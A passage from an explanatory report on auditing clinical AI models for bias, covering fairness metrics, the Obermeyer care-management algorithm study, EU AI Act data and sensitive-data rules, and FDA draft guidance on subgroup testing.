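Chouldechova showed that if a yes-or-no flag has equal predictive value in two groups with different rates of illness, its sensitivity and specificity can't both be equal across those groups. Her equation allows an exception for a model with no false alarms, but few clinical models come close to that.

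Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica showed that its error rates were worse for Black defendants, and its maker replied that its predictive values were equal for Black and White defendants. Both could be right because the recorded reoffending rates in the data differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. The same dispute could arise over almost any clinical model, since few diseases are equally common at all ages, in both sexes and in every ethnic group.

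An auditor therefore has to choose a measure, and the sensible choice depends on how clinicians use the model's output. For a triage tool such as CXRDetectAI, a missed case means a delay, so equal sensitivity across groups matters most. If a flag leads to an invasive procedure, unequal predictive values mean one group undergoes more needless procedures for each case of disease found. A risk percentage that doctors read directly should be calibrated in each group. The auditor has to choose before seeing the results, because otherwise a company can report whichever measure its model passes. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) calls this "fairness hacking".

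Demographic parity, which requires the model to flag the same share of each group, is rarely suitable in medicine. Hardt and colleagues point out that it would rule out even a perfect model whenever the condition is more common in one group. American employment regulators use a softer version, the "80% rule", under which no group's acceptance rate should be below 80% of the highest group's (Kusner and Loftus, reprinted in Responsible Data Science, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*). The model in the table flags 26% of group A and 14% of group B, a ratio of 54%, so it would fail the rule even though its sensitivity and specificity are identical in both groups.

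### An algorithm that predicted cost

All four measures depend on knowing who is really ill. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 study by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, showed what can happen when the recorded outcome measures something other than illness. It examined a widely used American commercial algorithm that ranks patients for extra care, called "high-risk care management". By industry estimates, companies and health systems apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

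The researchers worked with a large academic hospital to study its primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 described themselves as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and it referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors for consideration. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs and scores, which outsiders rarely get for a commercial product, and linked them to each patient's diagnoses, laboratory results and costs in the following year.

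At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had higher blood pressure and more poorly controlled diabetes. To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

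The algorithm used insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, and it did this well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poorer access to care, lower trust in doctors and discrimination by doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the case and calls this problem label bias, where the label is the outcome a model learns to predict.

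An auditor who compared the algorithm's predictions with its own target, cost, would have passed it, because the scores were calibrated to costs in both groups. The problem appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with a separate measure of health. That measure was also imperfect. Patients who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so the study probably understated the gap.

Doctors corrected little of the bias in the scores. Of the patients who joined the care programme, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, random selection would have made that share 18.3%, and selecting those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. A rule that relies on clinicians to notice bad scores would have helped these patients little.

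The researchers reduced the bias by changing the target the model was trained to predict. They trained new models on the same kind of data, still without race. When the model predicted cost, 14.1% of its highest-risk group was Black, and when it predicted active chronic conditions, 26.7% was. The chronic-conditions model's highest-risk group accounted for less of the total spending (12.1%, down from 16.5%) but more of the chronic illness (14.8%, up from 10.5%). The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. That figure probably overstates the improvement a little, since the new target included health and the test measured health. It also doesn't show whether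 patients' health improved.

Diagnostic models can have the same problem in a less obvious form. Auditors of an X-ray tool usually treat radiologists' readings as correct, so if radiologists overlook a condition more often in one group, a model that overlooks the same cases will appear accurate. Roller and colleagues found that about 30% of the urgency labels in a German emergency department's records were wrong. They also note that staff tend to rate children as too urgent, and patients with heart and breathing symptoms as not urgent enough. According to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, doctors had underdiagnosed lung disease in Black patients, and in 2023 a panel of the American Thoracic Society concluded that doctors should stop considering race when interpreting lung function. A model trained on the older diagnoses could repeat the underdiagnosis and still score well when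 tested against them.

### How the rules define bias

The EU AI Act doesn't define bias, as Meding points out. Article 10(2)(f), in the amended text that Osborne Clarke published, requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are "likely to affect the health and safety of persons", harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It gives special weight to cases where a model's outputs influence its later inputs. For example, patients whom a model ranks low may have fewer tests, and therefore fewer recorded diagnoses for the next version to learn from. Article 10(2)(g) requires providers to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases found.

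The words about health and safety don't require a protected characteristic, so they cover a model that performs worse on one make of scanner as well as one that performs worse in women. They could support a test of sensitivity, predictive value or calibration, as long as a gap would affect somebody's health. But the article doesn't specify which measure to use, which groups to compare or how large a gap is acceptable. It also concerns data sets, and a company can examine its data thoroughly without calculating the model's error rate in each group. Article 10(2)(d) is more useful when a model has been trained to predict the wrong thing, because it covers the assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A provider that took this seriously would have to write down that it was using cost to stand for illness, and a reviewer could then object.

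The reference to prohibited discrimination brings in a separate body of law. Meding explains that direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, even without intent. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a protected group, though an organisation can justify the practice by showing a legitimate aim and appropriate means. Most performance gaps in clinical models would fall under indirect discrimination, since the software applies the same rule to everyone. A hospital could therefore defend a tool with lower sensitivity in one group if it served a legitimate aim and nothing better was available, and no fixed percentage gap determines the outcome.

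It is also unsettled whether the EU's Court of Justice recognises discrimination that arises only from a combination of characteristics. This matters for results like the intensive-care model's lowest published score, which was among Black women.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance defines AI bias as a potential "tendency to produce incorrect results in a systematic, but sometimes unforeseeable way", which can affect safety and effectiveness in all or some of the intended patients. Its examples of subsets include healthcare settings and input devices as well as sex and age. Under this definition, a model that was systematically wrong for every patient would count as biased, even though comparing groups would not reveal it.

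The definition fits sensitivity and specificity best, because both count incorrect results. It also fits calibration if a wrong probability is an incorrect result. It fits equal predictive value less well, because the model in the table is no more likely to be wrong about ill or healthy patients in group B than in group A. The care-management algorithm arguably falls outside the definition, because its cost predictions were correct. But the introduction to the same document refers to collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups "similarly", including groups defined by race and ethnicity. A reviewer could use that sentence to question the choice of prediction target, though the document is only draft guidance.

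American civil rights law covers how people are treated rather than how accurate software is. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a regulation that applied this ban to decision support tools in patient care. It set no limit on differences in sensitivity, predictive value or calibration, so a difference in any of these could be evidence of discrimination but would not decide a case by itself. The regulation also gave hospitals duties of their own, including looking for tools that use protected characteristics as inputs. That search would have found the care-management algorithm because it used age and sex, although it did not use race.

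Error rates matter most to claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than others. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such claims low priority, which makes federal enforcement over a model with unequal error rates less likely. Statistical tests alone can't replace that enforcement. Chouldechova stresses that disparate impact is a social and ethical concept, and that an instrument that passes a fairness test can still have a disparate impact because of how people use it.

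### Is every gap unfair?

There is a good argument that a model is biased if it misses the same condition more often in one group of patients than in another. When two patients have the same collapsed lung, one shouldn't be less likely to be flagged, and so wait longer, because of a group she did not choose to belong to. Hardt and colleagues add an argument about incentives. If a model must satisfy equalised odds, it can't perform better for the majority than for everyone else, so a company that wants a better product has to collect better data on the patients it serves worst. The company has less reason to do so if regulators excuse gaps between groups.

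But equality is easy to achieve in useless ways. A program that flagged every X-ray would satisfy equalised odds. A manufacturer could also close a gap by making the model worse for the group it serves best, which would help nobody. A better method, proposed by Hardt and colleagues, is to use a different cut-off score for each group. Lowering the cut-off for a group with low sensitivity catches more of its ill patients but also causes more false alarms. However, the software would need to know each patient's group, and treating two patients with the same score differently because of their ethnicity might itself be direct discrimination.

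Some diseases are also harder to detect in some groups. Roller and colleagues tested a German model that predicts whether a transplanted kidney will fail within 360 days. By the stricter measure used for the intensive-care model, it scored 0.72 for younger patients and 0.51 for older ones, and 0.61 for men and 0.49 for women. One possible reason is that doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle, and the estimate is less reliable in frail people who have little muscle. The data also contained more men, and the model used raw creatinine where an estimate adjusted for sex might have served women better. A medical explanation for a gap often suggests how to narrow it. Here, the developers could have adjusted for sex, and they could look for a marker that depends less on muscle.

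Pfohl and colleagues offer a way to check such explanations. If a disease is more common in one group but looks exactly the same in both, a model that does not use group membership will have equal sensitivity and specificity in the two groups, and only the predictive values will differ. A company therefore can't attribute a gap in sensitivity to disease rates alone; something else must differ, such as the severity of the cases or how the disease appears on an image. The researchers recommend reweighting the test data so that the groups are alike in characteristics such as age or severity. If the gap disappears, the mix of patients explains it. However, the data may contain only patients whom somebody chose to test. If that choice depended on both how ill they were and their group, the comparison can mislead unless the auditor knows how patients were selected.

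The other main reply is that an unequal model may still help everyone. Roller and colleagues think a biased model with clear warnings can be beneficial, especially where doctors have no other decision support, though they insist that disclosure must not replace efforts to improve the model. As an invented example, suppose every patient with a collapsed lung waits 60 minutes for a radiologist to read their chest X-ray. After the hospital installs a triage tool, flagged patients wait 10 minutes and unflagged ones wait 70, because others now go ahead of them. If the tool catches 95% of cases in men and 85% in women, the average wait falls to 13 minutes for men and 19 for women. Women wait longer than men but much less than before, so withdrawing the tool would harm them. However, the patients it misses wait ten minutes longer than before, and more of them are women.

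This defence depends on comparing the model with what happened before it, and an audit of error rates alone does not make that comparison. The defence is also weaker when the benefit is scarce. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that care-management programmes have limited capacity, so when the algorithm gave a place to a healthier White patient, a sicker Black patient could lose it.

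## Documenting data quality and using sensitive data to test for bias

The AI Act approaches bias mainly through data. Article 10 sets quality criteria for the data sets used to develop a high-risk model, and Annex IV lists what the manufacturer must document about them. Both will apply to makers of AI medical devices from August 2028. Comparing results between ethnic groups requires data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law generally forbids manufacturers to use. In July 2026, lawmakers widened the exception that lets organisations use such data to look for bias.

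### Article 10, paragraph by paragraph

The Act divides data by use. Developers fit the model to training data, tune it on validation data and keep testing data for an independent check before release. The FDA uses "validation" for that last check, so the word can refer to different X-rays in European and American files. Paragraph 1 applies the quality criteria to all three kinds. If a program doesn't learn from data, for example because doctors wrote its rules by hand, paragraph 6 applies the criteria only to the testing data.

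Paragraph 2, as published by Osborne Clarke, requires suitable data management practices and lists what they must cover. The list begins with design choices and the origin of the data, including the original purpose of collecting personal data. For instance, insurers collect claims to pay bills, so a developer who records that purpose has reason to ask whether claims measure illness. A later item, on assumptions about what the data represent, addresses the same issue directly.

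The practices must also cover labelling, cleaning and other preparation. Cleaning can itself introduce bias. Many blurred or tilted X-rays come from patients too ill to stand, so if a developer discards these images, the model will learn little about those patients. The provider must then assess whether it has enough suitable data, examine the data for harmful biases, and take measures against any it finds. It must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to fill them.

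Under paragraph 3, the data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Their statistical properties must suit the groups of people on whom hospitals will use the system. However, a representative data set can be useless for testing bias. In a region where 2% of patients are Black, a representative test set of 839 X-rays would include only 17 from Black patients, as NeurocareAI's did. Only five of those 17 showed effusions, and detecting all five is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 48%. To test for bias, the company would need more patients from small groups than a representative sample contains.

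A provider may meet these criteria by combining several data sets, which is sensible because few hospitals see every kind of patient. But if one hospital supplies most of the X-rays with effusions and another supplies most of the healthy ones, the model can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease, even though the combined data look balanced.

Paragraph 4 requires data sets to take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which hospitals will use the system. For CXRDetectAI this would include intensive care, where staff take portable X-rays of patients lying down. The requirement applies only to the extent that the intended purpose demands, and the provider writes the intended purpose. A provider with poor results on portable X-rays could therefore exclude them from the intended purpose instead of improving the model. This protects patients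 only if hospitals notice and respect the restriction.

### What Annex IV puts in the file

The provider must draw up the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, the documentation must describe what the system optimises, the assumptions behind the main design choices (including those about the people the system is for) and any trade-offs. Where relevant, it must include datasheets on the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data. It must also describe the testing procedure, including the metrics for accuracy and "potentially discriminatory impacts", and contain test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must explain why its performance metrics suit the system, so a company that reported only predictive value for a triage tool would have to justify that choice.

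Point 3 of the annex is the most useful for a bias audit. It requires documentation of the system's "degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" and foreseeable sources of discrimination. This goes further than Article 10, which concerns only data sets. But every item in the annex is required only "as applicable to the relevant AI system", and the annex doesn't name the groups. Small and mid-sized companies may submit the same elements on a simplified form, which the Commission has yet to draw up. Notified bodies will have to accept this form, so how it treats accuracy by group will matter.

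The Act doesn't give hospitals or patients a right to see this file. Notified bodies can examine it. For devices, they can also request full access to the data sets where their task requires it, demand further tests, or run tests themselves. If the training data don't meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the model before applying again. National bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work.

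A notified body may certify a device without reviewing its documentation. MDCG 2025-6, a guidance document from the Medical Device Coordination Group of member states' representatives (MDCG, 2025), confirms that the usual sampling rules apply to AI devices. For devices in Class IIa or IIb, the notified body must examine the documentation of at least one representative device in each category or group before it issues a certificate. A company with four similar X-ray tools could therefore get its certificate after a review of just one.

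### One file for two laws, and the American draft

Article 11(2) requires a single set of technical documentation for a device covered by both the AI Act and the MDR. MDCG strongly encourages manufacturers to build the AI Act material into their existing documents and procedures to avoid keeping two risk files or two test reports for one product. Manufacturers must still comply fully with both laws. The guidance, which the EU's AI Board also endorsed, is not legally binding and predates the 2026 amendments. It postpones the details of how Article 10 applies to medical devices until the Commission has adopted its general guidelines on high-risk systems.

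The MDR file already describes the software and its architecture, data processing, risk management and clinical evidence. MDCG says that the clinical data must be representative of the device's intended use, and that data collection should cover characteristics such as age, sex, race, ethnicity, location and medical condition in a sample of adequate size, partly to identify subgroups in which the model may underperform. This comes close to asking for a subgroup test. However, MDCG also acknowledges that the MDR doesn't explicitly address risks specific to AI, so a manufacturer could argue that the regulation doesn't require a breakdown by ethnicity.

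The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance is the most concrete of the three on data management. It recommends that a company name the clinical sites, give the collection dates and describe the limitations of each data set. Companies should keep test data away from the developers and generally take them from sites that did not supply the training data. Companies may clean training data, but they should process test data only as the finished product would in use. If a company removed poor images from the test set, it would measure accuracy on patients who are easier to X-ray than those the product will be used on.

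The draft is similarly detailed about the reference standard, the best available evidence of each patient's true condition. If clinicians set it, the company should report how many took part, their qualifications, what information they could see and how often they disagreed. It should also report how it handled unclear cases. A model can appear less accurate in a group simply because radiologists find that group's images harder to read, so these details matter when testing for bias.

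| | AI Act | FDA draft | MDR file, as MDCG describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding from August 2028 for devices | Not binding | The MDR binds, the description does not |
| Origin of data | Collection process, source, original purpose | Named sites, dates, suitability of existing databases | Robust data from well-designed studies |
| Representativeness | People and setting, "sufficiently" | Disease, demographics, equipment and sites, with at least three US sites as an example | Patients, setting and measurements, in an adequate sample |
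| Results by group | Accuracy for specific groups, as applicable | Analysis by each relevant characteristic | Identify subgroups where the model may underperform |

### A filled-in example

The entries below are a hypothetical excerpt from the file that NeurocareAI would need for CXRDetectAI in the EU. The test results and numbers of test X-rays are real, but the figures on training data and disagreement between radiologists are invented.

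| Item in Article 10 | Meets the wording but would not reveal a bias | Would reveal a bias |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of data | X-rays from several hospitals and makes of scanner, taken for patient care | Samsung: 6,000 training X-rays, 25% with effusion. Fujifilm: 2,000 training X-rays, 70% with effusion |
| Labelling | Three US radiologists read every test X-ray | The radiologists disagreed on 6% of X-rays of patients standing and 18% of those of patients lying down |
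| Examination for bias | The data include men and women, all adult ages and several makes of scanner. No bias found | Specificity for effusion was 97.9% on Samsung machines and 81.0% on Fujifilm machines |
| Gaps | Race was not available for some X-rays | Race was unknown for most of the 839 test X-rays. Only 17 came from patients recorded as Black, five of them with an effusion |

The entries in the middle column could all be true, and each addresses its item in Article 10. A notified body might accept them, although it could cite point 3 of Annex IV to ask for accuracy figures for each patient group.

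A reviewer could see a problem in the invented training figures before anyone ran the model. If effusions were much more common in the Fujifilm images, the model could learn to treat the look of a Fujifilm image as a sign of effusion and raise false alarms for healthy patients whose hospital used Fujifilm machines. The FDA describes an extreme case in which the same instrument took the images of every diseased patient. NeurocareAI attributed its real Fujifilm result to how the equipment renders images. A count of ill and healthy training patients for each make of scanner would help a reviewer decide between the two explanations, and it requires no sensitive data beyond what the company already holds.

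### The unfinished European standards

A technical standard could give companies a way to measure whether data are "sufficiently representative". CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing one standard on data sets and another on bias. According to an overview from the Council of the EU, these will supplement broader AI Act standards on subjects such as risk and quality management.

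DIN, Germany's standards institute, has a project page titled *Artificial Intelligence* for each standard. According to the page for the data set standard, prEN 18284, it will include metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. The page for the bias standard, prEN 18283, lists an English draft dated November 2026. The draft covers bias in the data and in the algorithm's design, as well as bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification" of the system. If the final text relies on that specification, a company may largely decide for itself which differences count, and a gap that nobody had specified as unwanted could be missed.

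The choice of measures was still open in mid-2025. Davenport, the working group's convenor, outlined the June 2025 draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* and marked the section on measures of bias "help welcomed". A draft normally goes through an enquiry, in which national members and others comment, and then a formal vote. Under a temporary procedure from October 2025, certain AI Act standards can skip the vote if the enquiry is positive. The committee will then deal with comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first edition could therefore appear unchanged even if a patient group objected to the choice of bias measures during the enquiry.

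A July 2026 list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité shows the quality management standard, EN 18286, as published. Before a published standard can bring the presumption of compliance, the European Commission must check it against the Act and submit it for reference in the Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The bias standard is still a draft, so manufacturers must choose their own method for now. Annex IV requires a detailed description of that method wherever no harmonised standard applies.

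### Why ethnicity data are a legal problem

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing special-category data unless an exception applies. These data include racial or ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex, age or the make of a scanner. X-rays and diagnoses are health data, so a manufacturer already needs an exception to use them. But a legal basis for treating a patient, or for training a model on her X-ray, doesn't automatically allow a company to add her ethnicity and use it to test a product.

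Several exceptions could apply, covering explicit consent from patients, the management of health services, the quality and safety of medical devices, and research. Most of these depend on further EU or national law, so a test lawful in one country may not be lawful in another. Consent can also distort the sample, because patients who distrust the health system may be more likely to refuse.

Article 4a of the AI Act relies on a different exception, Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR, which covers a "substantial public interest" that EU or national law recognises. In the recitals to the 2026 amendments, the EU said that detecting and correcting bias is such an interest because it protects people from harm, including discrimination. The AI Act therefore supplies the legal basis that the GDPR requires, but only under strict conditions.

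### The conditions in Article 4a

The use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. NeurocareAI would need to know patients' ethnicity to learn whether its program misses more collapsed lungs in Black patients, but not to investigate the program's false alarms on Fujifilm machines. It could not justify collecting patients' religion for either purpose.

The organisation must first establish that it cannot test for bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. Synthetic X-rays, which are generated by a computer, can show how a model responds to a change that developers know how to simulate, such as brightness, but they are poor evidence about a difference between real groups that nobody has yet measured. Anonymised X-rays with an ethnicity label would be much better if nobody could trace them back to a patient, but that is hard to ensure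 when a hospital has only five patients with a given condition and ethnicity.

There must be technical limits on re-using the data, so a company could not, for example, use ethnicity data held for a bias test in its marketing. The data must also have up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and patient numbers with codes and keeping the key separately. Access must be strictly controlled, documented and limited to authorised people under a duty of confidentiality.

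The next condition bars other parties from receiving the data or otherwise gaining access to them. It is the most awkward condition for an audit because an audit of small groups usually has to pool patient data from several hospitals. If NeurocareAI asked 20 hospitals for X-rays labelled by ethnicity, each hospital would be sending sensitive data to another party, so the hospitals could hardly rely on Article 4a as their legal basis. The condition also seems to conflict with the notified body's right of access to the test data, and the Act doesn't explain how to reconcile the two.

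A practical way around this is for each hospital to run the comparison itself and send only the totals. If one hospital reports that the program detected 18 of 20 collapsed lungs in a group and another reports 25 of 30 in the same group, the combined sensitivity is 43 out of 50, or 86%, the same as pooled records would give. The hospitals would still have to take care with very small totals, which can identify people.

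The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This protects patients but makes it harder to repeat tests. If NeurocareAI finds a gap and closes it by retraining the model, it must then delete the ethnicity data. When it releases another version a year later, it cannot compare the two versions on the same labelled patients. It can keep its signed test reports if they contain only totals.

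Finally, the organisation's GDPR records must state why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough. A hospital would need only a short document for this, but it must write it before an investigator asks for it.

### Who may use Article 4a, and whether anybody must

The original AI Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, in Article 10(5), which the 2026 amendments deleted. Article 4a extends it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. A hospital can now rely on it to test CXRDetectAI on its own patients. So can an insurer that ranks patients for extra care, even if its program falls outside the high-risk category. Article 4a does not list independent auditors or academics. They would have to use the research exception or work on behalf of a provider or deployer, and if they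 do the latter, it is unclear whether they count as "other parties".

The permission to use sensitive data to test for bias took effect with the amending regulation on 27 July 2026. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* includes Article 4a in Chapter I of the Act, which already applies, while the data criteria in Article 10 do not yet apply. According to the recitals, providers should be able to look for bias while they prepare for the later duties.

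Read literally, the exemption for older systems in Article 111(2) would prevent a hospital from using the permission in Article 4a to test an old, unchanged model, though such models may need testing most. Lawmakers are unlikely to have intended this, since they wanted the permission to be available early. A cautious hospital might still ask its data protection authority.

For deployers, and for providers of systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a of the Act permits bias detection without requiring it. Its second paragraph states that it creates no obligation "to conduct such bias detection and correction". A hospital that never compares a system's performance across ethnic groups does not breach Article 4a, though other duties may still apply to it.

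The claim is wrong, or at least incomplete, for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a only permits them to use sensitive data, but Article 10 will require them to examine their data for harmful bias and take measures against it. Providers might need ethnicity data to fulfil that duty. Article 10 covers biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, including discrimination by ethnicity. If a company has reason to suspect such a bias and no other data can reveal it, refusing to use the permission looks like a failure to carry out the examination. A company could argue that Article 4a uses the word "may", so it can examine its data by age, sex and scanner and leave ethnicity out, but this argument seems weaker. No court has decided the question, because the duty hasn't started. Whether a provider must repeat the examination once the model is in use is a separate question.

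The United Kingdom's Data Protection Act 2018 similarly allows organisations to process data on ethnicity and health to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment between groups. They may not use the data under that provision to make decisions about particular individuals. The provision has no list of conditions like the one in Article 4a, so a British hospital can probably audit by ethnicity more easily.

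### Missing, wrong and inferred ethnicity

Legal permission to use sensitive data does not help if nobody recorded the data, and many hospitals in continental Europe do not routinely ask patients about ethnicity. American hospitals commonly do ask, but the answers may not reach the people who test a model. NeurocareAI lacked ethnicity data for most of its test X-rays. In its draft guidance, the FDA accepts that some characteristics may be unavailable, depending on the source of the data. It recommends that the company then explain why and justify using the data without them. A company can follow this recommendation and still not know whether its model is biased.

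Missing ethnicity records distort an audit most when the patients without them differ from the rest. For example, staff may not question a patient who arrives unconscious, and that patient is also more likely to have a poor-quality X-ray taken lying down. Suppose 100 patients from an ethnic group have collapsed lungs, and the hospital recorded ethnicity for 40 of them. If the program caught 38 of the 40, its sensitivity in the group appears to be 95%. The true figure could be anywhere from 38% to 98%, depending on how many of the other 60 it caught. The auditor can narrow that range by checking how the program performed on all patients whose ethnicity is unknown. If it did badly on them, the 95% is probably too high.

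A completed field can also be wrong, or two organisations can define it differently. The FDA gives the example of a hospital and a manufacturer that both have a field called "sex", but one records sex at birth and the other records what patients report. A clerk may have guessed a patient's ethnicity from their appearance or name, and two hospitals may use different ethnic categories.

Random errors of this kind make a gap look smaller than it is. If they are unrelated to the model's own errors, then

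observed gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

where a is the share of ill patients labelled as belonging to the minority who really do belong to it, and b is the corresponding share for the majority. Suppose a model catches 95% of cases in the majority and 88% in the minority, a gap of seven points. If 70% of the minority labels and 97% of the majority labels are correct, the auditor will see a gap of 4.7 points. An audit that required action at five points would pass the model.

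Some auditors might fill the empty fields with a proxy, such as a surname or postcode. Errors in a proxy are often not random, and they can exaggerate a gap as well as hide one. Suppose two districts each have 100 ill patients. In the first, 10 patients belong to an ethnic minority, and the model catches 95% of cases. In the second, 50 belong to the minority, and the model catches 85% because the hospital has older scanners. Within each district, the model does equally well for both ethnic groups.

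Across both districts, the model catches 86.7% of cases in the minority and 91.4% in the majority, a gap of 4.8 points. An auditor who treated everyone in the second district as belonging to the minority would find a gap of 10 points, which is actually the difference between the two hospitals. The auditor would then overstate the ethnic gap and might overlook the scanners that caused it.

Using proxies doesn't avoid the legal problem either. In a 2022 judgment about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic count as sensitive. A company that guesses patients' ethnicity from their surnames is therefore very likely processing special-category data, and its data are less accurate than if it had asked them. Postcodes used only to compare districts are less sensitive, and an organisation may have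 to consider them first, because Article 4a requires it to show that other data would not be enough. The organisation could record a reason like the one in the two-district example.

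## Testing subgroups before a model reaches the market

A company that knows the age, sex and ethnicity of its test patients can easily split the model's results by group. American and European rules encourage companies to do this before release, and sometimes require it. The rules seldom specify how many patients each group needs, or how poor a result in one group would keep the model off the market.

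### What a company has to show the FDA

In a 510(k), the company compares its device with the predicate on intended use, technology and test results, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices contains a sample summary for a fictitious program that screens heart tracings for "Disease X". In one table, which covers all patients together, the program has a sensitivity of 87% against the predicate's 82%, a specificity of 83% against 81%, and a positive predictive value of 56% against 53%.

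A new device can outperform its predicate overall, which need not contain AI, and still be worse for some patients. Suppose a fifth of the people with Disease X are elderly and the predicate finds 82% of cases at every age. The new program finds 90% of cases in younger patients and 75% in elderly ones. Its overall sensitivity is 87%, five percentage points higher than the predicate's, but it misses seven more of every 100 elderly patients with the disease. A reviewer could ask for results by age and object to them, but the equivalence test doesn't expressly require the new device to match the predicate in every group.

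The FDA can set special controls in De Novo decisions, which are a firmer way to require subgroup testing than guidance. One such control requires makers of triage software like CXRDetectAI to test enough cases from important cohorts. If a device type has no such control, subgroup testing depends on guidance and on what a reviewer chooses to ask.

The FDA can also exempt a Class II device type from the 510(k) requirement. According to the Congressional Research Service, an exemption had been under consideration for several types of AI radiology device. In April 2026 the agency rejected a petition for a partial exemption covering certain software (Al-Faruque, *This Week at FDA*, 2026). Under an exemption, companies would still have had to validate their products, but no FDA reviewer would have seen the results before release.

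### The draft's advice on subgroups

In the draft, the FDA recommends that companies write a subgroup analysis plan before they run the study. The plan should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment. Where relevant, it should also cover the user's skill and the device's settings. A company without demographic data should explain how it has controlled the risk of not doing the analysis.

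The number of patients a study needs from a subgroup depends on what the company claims. If the company makes a specific performance claim about the subgroup, the study should include enough patients to support that claim statistically. If it makes no claim, it need only try to include "reasonable numbers", so that the results are meaningful. A company that claims nothing about Black patients can therefore test its model on fewer of them than a company that advertises good results for them. The FDA probably had practical reasons for this, since a study with adequate numbers in every subgroup could be enormous, but the model may work worst for the patients the company makes no claim about.

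The draft is stricter about the main result than about subgroup results. The company should set a goal for the main result in advance and compare it with the confidence limit, because an estimate alone doesn't account for chance. In the Disease X example, the lower 95% limit had to reach 75% for sensitivity and 50% for positive predictive value, but no subgroup had its own goal.

The Disease X study has 25,000 patients from five health systems, far more than most companies could collect, but it still has gaps. Its tables give sensitivity by race, age, recording machine and hospital, but not by sex. The study excluded patients whose race or age was missing, so the tables are complete but those patients went untested. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders made up 0.3% of the sample, or about 75 people. If the disease was as common among them as among everyone else, about 15 had it. If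 the program had found 13 of those 15, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would have run from 62% to 96%.

Some models reject poor images before analysing them, and the FDA warns that the rejected images may be the hard ones. Suppose 50 patients in a group have collapsed lungs, and the software rejects ten of their X-rays and detects the condition in 36 of the other 40. The company could report a sensitivity of 90%, but counting the rejected X-rays as misses would lower it to 72%. The FDA recommends this worst-case calculation for the study as a whole. Doing it for each group would be more informative, since the software may reject more images in some groups than in others.

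For tools that help a doctor reach a diagnosis, the draft favours reader studies, in which doctors interpret the same cases with and without the software. Unlike a test of the software alone, such as NeurocareAI's, a reader study can show whether doctors correct a model's errors in one group or accept them.

The FDA also recommends that the labelling explain how the device performs in important subgroups at each cut-off score the user can select. Poor performance in a subgroup could make the device unsafe for those patients and may lead to a narrower intended use. Developers can present this information in a model card, a short summary of what the model does, how it was developed and how well it performs. The FDA's example card covers accuracy with confidence intervals, known biases, patients poorly represented in the data, and instructions for testing the model at a hospital before use.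 A hospital planning an audit would want all of these, but the card is optional and the FDA prescribes no format.

### Still a draft

The FDA issued this guidance as a draft on 7 January 2025 and appears not to have finalised it by early December 2026. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, for documents the agency would publish if resources allowed. In April 2026, Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, said the centre was going through the comments and still planned to finish the guidance (MedTech Dive, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that on 1 October the FDA made it a top priority for fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027.

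### What 36 out of 40 can support

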